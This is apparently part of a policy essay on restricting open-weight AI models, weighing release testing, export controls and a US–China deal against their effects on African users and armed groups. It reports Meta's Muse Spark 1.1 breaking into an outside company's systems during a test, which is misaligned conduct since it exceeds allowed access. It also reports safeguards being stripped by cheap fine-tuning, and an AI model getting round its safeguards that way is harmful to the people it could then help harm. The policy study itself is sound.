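Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. If governments do so without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, so authorities would see less of what people do with AI.

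Part of his evidence is that smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees used forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on weights. They also don't show that evasion would cancel out the benefit of such a restriction, because a rule that some people break can still delay many others.

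Gomes would build the safeguards into the chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. He suggests starting with three rules: signed records of large training runs, a ban on unregistered copies of the most capable models, and regular check-ins. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking.

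These chips are still a proposal, and existing chips would remain in use for years. The scheme also targets data centres, so it would do little about a small model on a laptop. And it would bring back some of the dependence that open weights remove. A hospital whose server had to renew its permission every few months would again rely on an outside decision, even if it were made in Addis Ababa instead of Washington.

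Controls could also hinder safety research. With the weights, an African researcher can study why a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, then train it to refuse in both. Researchers who depend on a company's permission may not get it. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the Brookings essay, said developers responded with scepticism when he asked for access to models.

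The same essay explains that open weights are not enough, because sub-Saharan countries average 87 power cuts a year, compared with one in North America, and visa rules keep African researchers away from the networks where others share their work. It recommends that these researchers specialise in tests that developers need, such as those in African languages, and that governments negotiate for access to models. Companies could therefore offset some of the harm of a restriction by giving African evaluators access to closed models before release. None of the 12 projects that Adan and colleagues studied had such access.

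Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that open weights do not remove dependence on foreign suppliers. A ministry still needs the developer for its next model, and often relies on the developer's country for chips, cloud services and training. Sharma compares this with Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese credit for a telephone network built by ZTE. The country got many more phone connections but lost bargaining power, and later split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Switching AI models is, for now, much easier than switching network suppliers. Sharma advises the United States to offer good open models with affordable computing and finance, because a ban on open-weight release would leave the market to China.

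Pausing the open-weight release of only the most capable new models would do a clinic little harm, though it would harm a bank's security team more. A short restriction on models that tests have shown to be dangerous is therefore much easier to defend than a general restriction on open weights.

### Rules for developers

The United States has mostly not restricted open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks. A year later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, indicated that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

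Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the question of whether to restrict open-weight models. The White House favoured bans on particular models over a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government institute or outside company can test the model by trying to get dangerous help from it. The testers need to remove its safeguards first, since users will be able to do so once the weights are public. Testing prevents harm only if somebody can then stop the release.

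Some critics consider safety rules for open models pointless for that reason. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, and Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect the examples and close the account. MacCarthy's argument is stronger when applied to what a model does in ordinary use. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a test, and he sees no reason to test its successor less carefully just because Meta plans to publish the weights.

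On 4 August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Congress may do more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release. Anthropic has proposed a narrower bill (summarised in Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A company would fall under it only if it built very large models and its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeded $1 billion. A federal judge could halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.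 The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so help with conventional bombs would not count. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and promise more oversight of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form of AI legislation is still unclear.

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the required documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents,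 whether or not they publish the weights.

The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This is above the European threshold, so their developers have these duties if they offer the models in the EU. The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model in the European market, but it cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Gomes identifies another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses at least about a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes far less.

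In a staged release, a developer offers a model to a few trusted users first and widens access as it learns about the risks. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI could have stopped there if the partners had found a serious problem, because it still controlled the weights.

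A developer that intends to publish weights can do the same until it publishes them. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but hardly enough for software companies to fix the flaws a new model can find in their products. Neither American law nor the EU's AI Act requires a waiting period.

**Filtered training data.** Developers decide whether to filter their training data, and filtering is the only safeguard here that stays in the weights after a download. It works better for specialised biological facts than for hacking, and it cannot change models that are already public. China's proposed export rules would give developers a different reason to filter. The rules would ban exports of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and require licences for many trained on "important" data, according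 to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. They are meant to protect Chinese secrets, but they show that a government can regulate a model based on its training data.

A developer can forbid certain uses of a model in its licence and sue anyone who breaks the terms. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Meta's Llama licence also restricts some commercial use. A cloud company with assets and lawyers will take such terms seriously, but an armed group will not, and no court order can make it delete its copy of the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how the model is used.

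### Rules for copies

Download sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to host a model that has failed a test, which would deter casual misusers and help companies that want to obey the law. But Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, and users constantly make new versions of existing ones. A program that looks for identical files would miss quantised or fine-tuned copies, so the site would need more elaborate ways to compare models. It also could not stop people from sharing copies on memory cards.

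Sharma reports that the US administration considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would affect many African developers, who often download models from American sites and run them on American clouds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

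**Limits by country.** A developer or site could block downloads from certain countries, just as some companies block access to hosted models. But people can get around the block with a VPN, and one person who downloads the weights can share them with everyone else in the country. An essay in Just Security calls such limits porous and recommends matching the manner of release to each model's risks. As with hosted models, a country limit would probably exclude more hospitals than armed groups.

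Under export controls, a government can require a licence before a company sends model weights abroad. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required this only for closed models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

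Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States. Every restriction Congress has enacted, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, applies to the government's own purchases or systems. In October 2026 the government extended this approach to civilian agencies, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Neither measure prevents a Kenyan company from downloading DeepSeek.

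China has gone further on paper. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on the core technology of large models, including their weights. A model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level in October.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk lists four such models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3.
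- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

China's commerce ministry cited the danger from "non-state actors or malicious entities" as one reason for its proposed export controls on AI technology, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But it also promised to exempt technology that is already public and to grant automatic licences for open-source work. Webster (2026) had written in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them, and the draft fits that description.

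The catalogue of controlled technologies was still a draft in mid-November, but a duty to register exports took effect immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that licensing weights to foreign users requires registration. It is less clear how the duty applies to a developer that posts a file online. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the duty did not stop the release of a leading model. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish before the rules are final, so the proposal may have led some to release models earlier.

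For African users, the proposal is mainly a warning about future models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so. The proposal could also affect where a ministry runs a Chinese model whose weights are not public. Putting a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, but automatic licences might be available if the Chinese provider owned the computers, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A ministry might then find it easier to use a Chinese company's data centre than its own.

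### An agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could bind the developers of most leading models. At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. Neither promised to limit the release of weights. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measured gaps between closed and open-weight models are shorter than a year.

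VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Officials also planned to discuss how to share testing methods and manage misuse. When Trump and Xi met again that month, they agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of their written statements. Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

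A narrow agreement is still possible, because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have a model that can attack power grids. It could start with a common test and a promise to delay the release of any model that fails. Each side would need a way to check the other's results, and both would have to persuade countries such as France and the United Arab Emirates, whose developers also publish weights, to join. No agreement could withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

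### Three cases

These controls affect an armed group and a hospital differently, and their effect also depends on whether the group uses hosted or downloaded models.

| Instrument | Boko Haram unit using hosted chatbots | Sahel group with an offline model | Nairobi hospital with open weights on its own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | No effect if the tests cover only open weights | May keep a dangerous future model from the group | Learns more about a new model, perhaps after a delay |
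| Staged release | Keeps the unit off some new hosted models for a time | Delays the next download | Delays the next download |
| Filtered training data | Weaker answers on filtered subjects, if hosted models are filtered too | Weaker answers from future models | May lose some medical knowledge |
| Licence terms | No effect | No effect | Has to comply |
| Checks by download sites | No effect | Makes a copy harder to find | Loses a convenient and fairly trustworthy source |
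| Limits by country | A VPN gets around them | One courier gets around them | Loses access if Kenya is on the list |
| Export controls on weights | No effect | May delay future models | May delay future models or end the supply |
| US–China agreement on weights | No effect | May delay future models | May delay future models |

The Boko Haram units described in Juelich's interviews used hosted chatbots, so controls on weights would have changed almost nothing for them. The relevant defences are refusals, account checks and warnings between companies. But if those improve, such a group has more reason to download a model instead, which raises the marginal risk of publishing weights and strengthens the case for testing open models.

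The claim that a Sahel group uses an offline Mistral model is unconfirmed, but it is a useful hard case. Nobody can delete the file from the group's laptop, and controls on later releases would probably miss small models. The compute needed to train a model is roughly:

training calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This took about 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft. A lower threshold would cover such models, but also many of those that African developers adapt for their own languages. The army's best chance of stopping the armed group from using such a model may be to seize the laptop it runs on.

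The Nairobi hospital can keep its present model under all these rules, but it risks being unable to replace the model when a better one appears, or to get a correction when doctors discover a dangerous error. An American rule that bound only American developers would leave it with Chinese models, while a Chinese export ban would leave it with American ones. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping its patient records and tests separate from any one model, so that its staff can check a replacement quickly. Regulators could help by letting hospitals, as well as American software companies, take part in staged releases.
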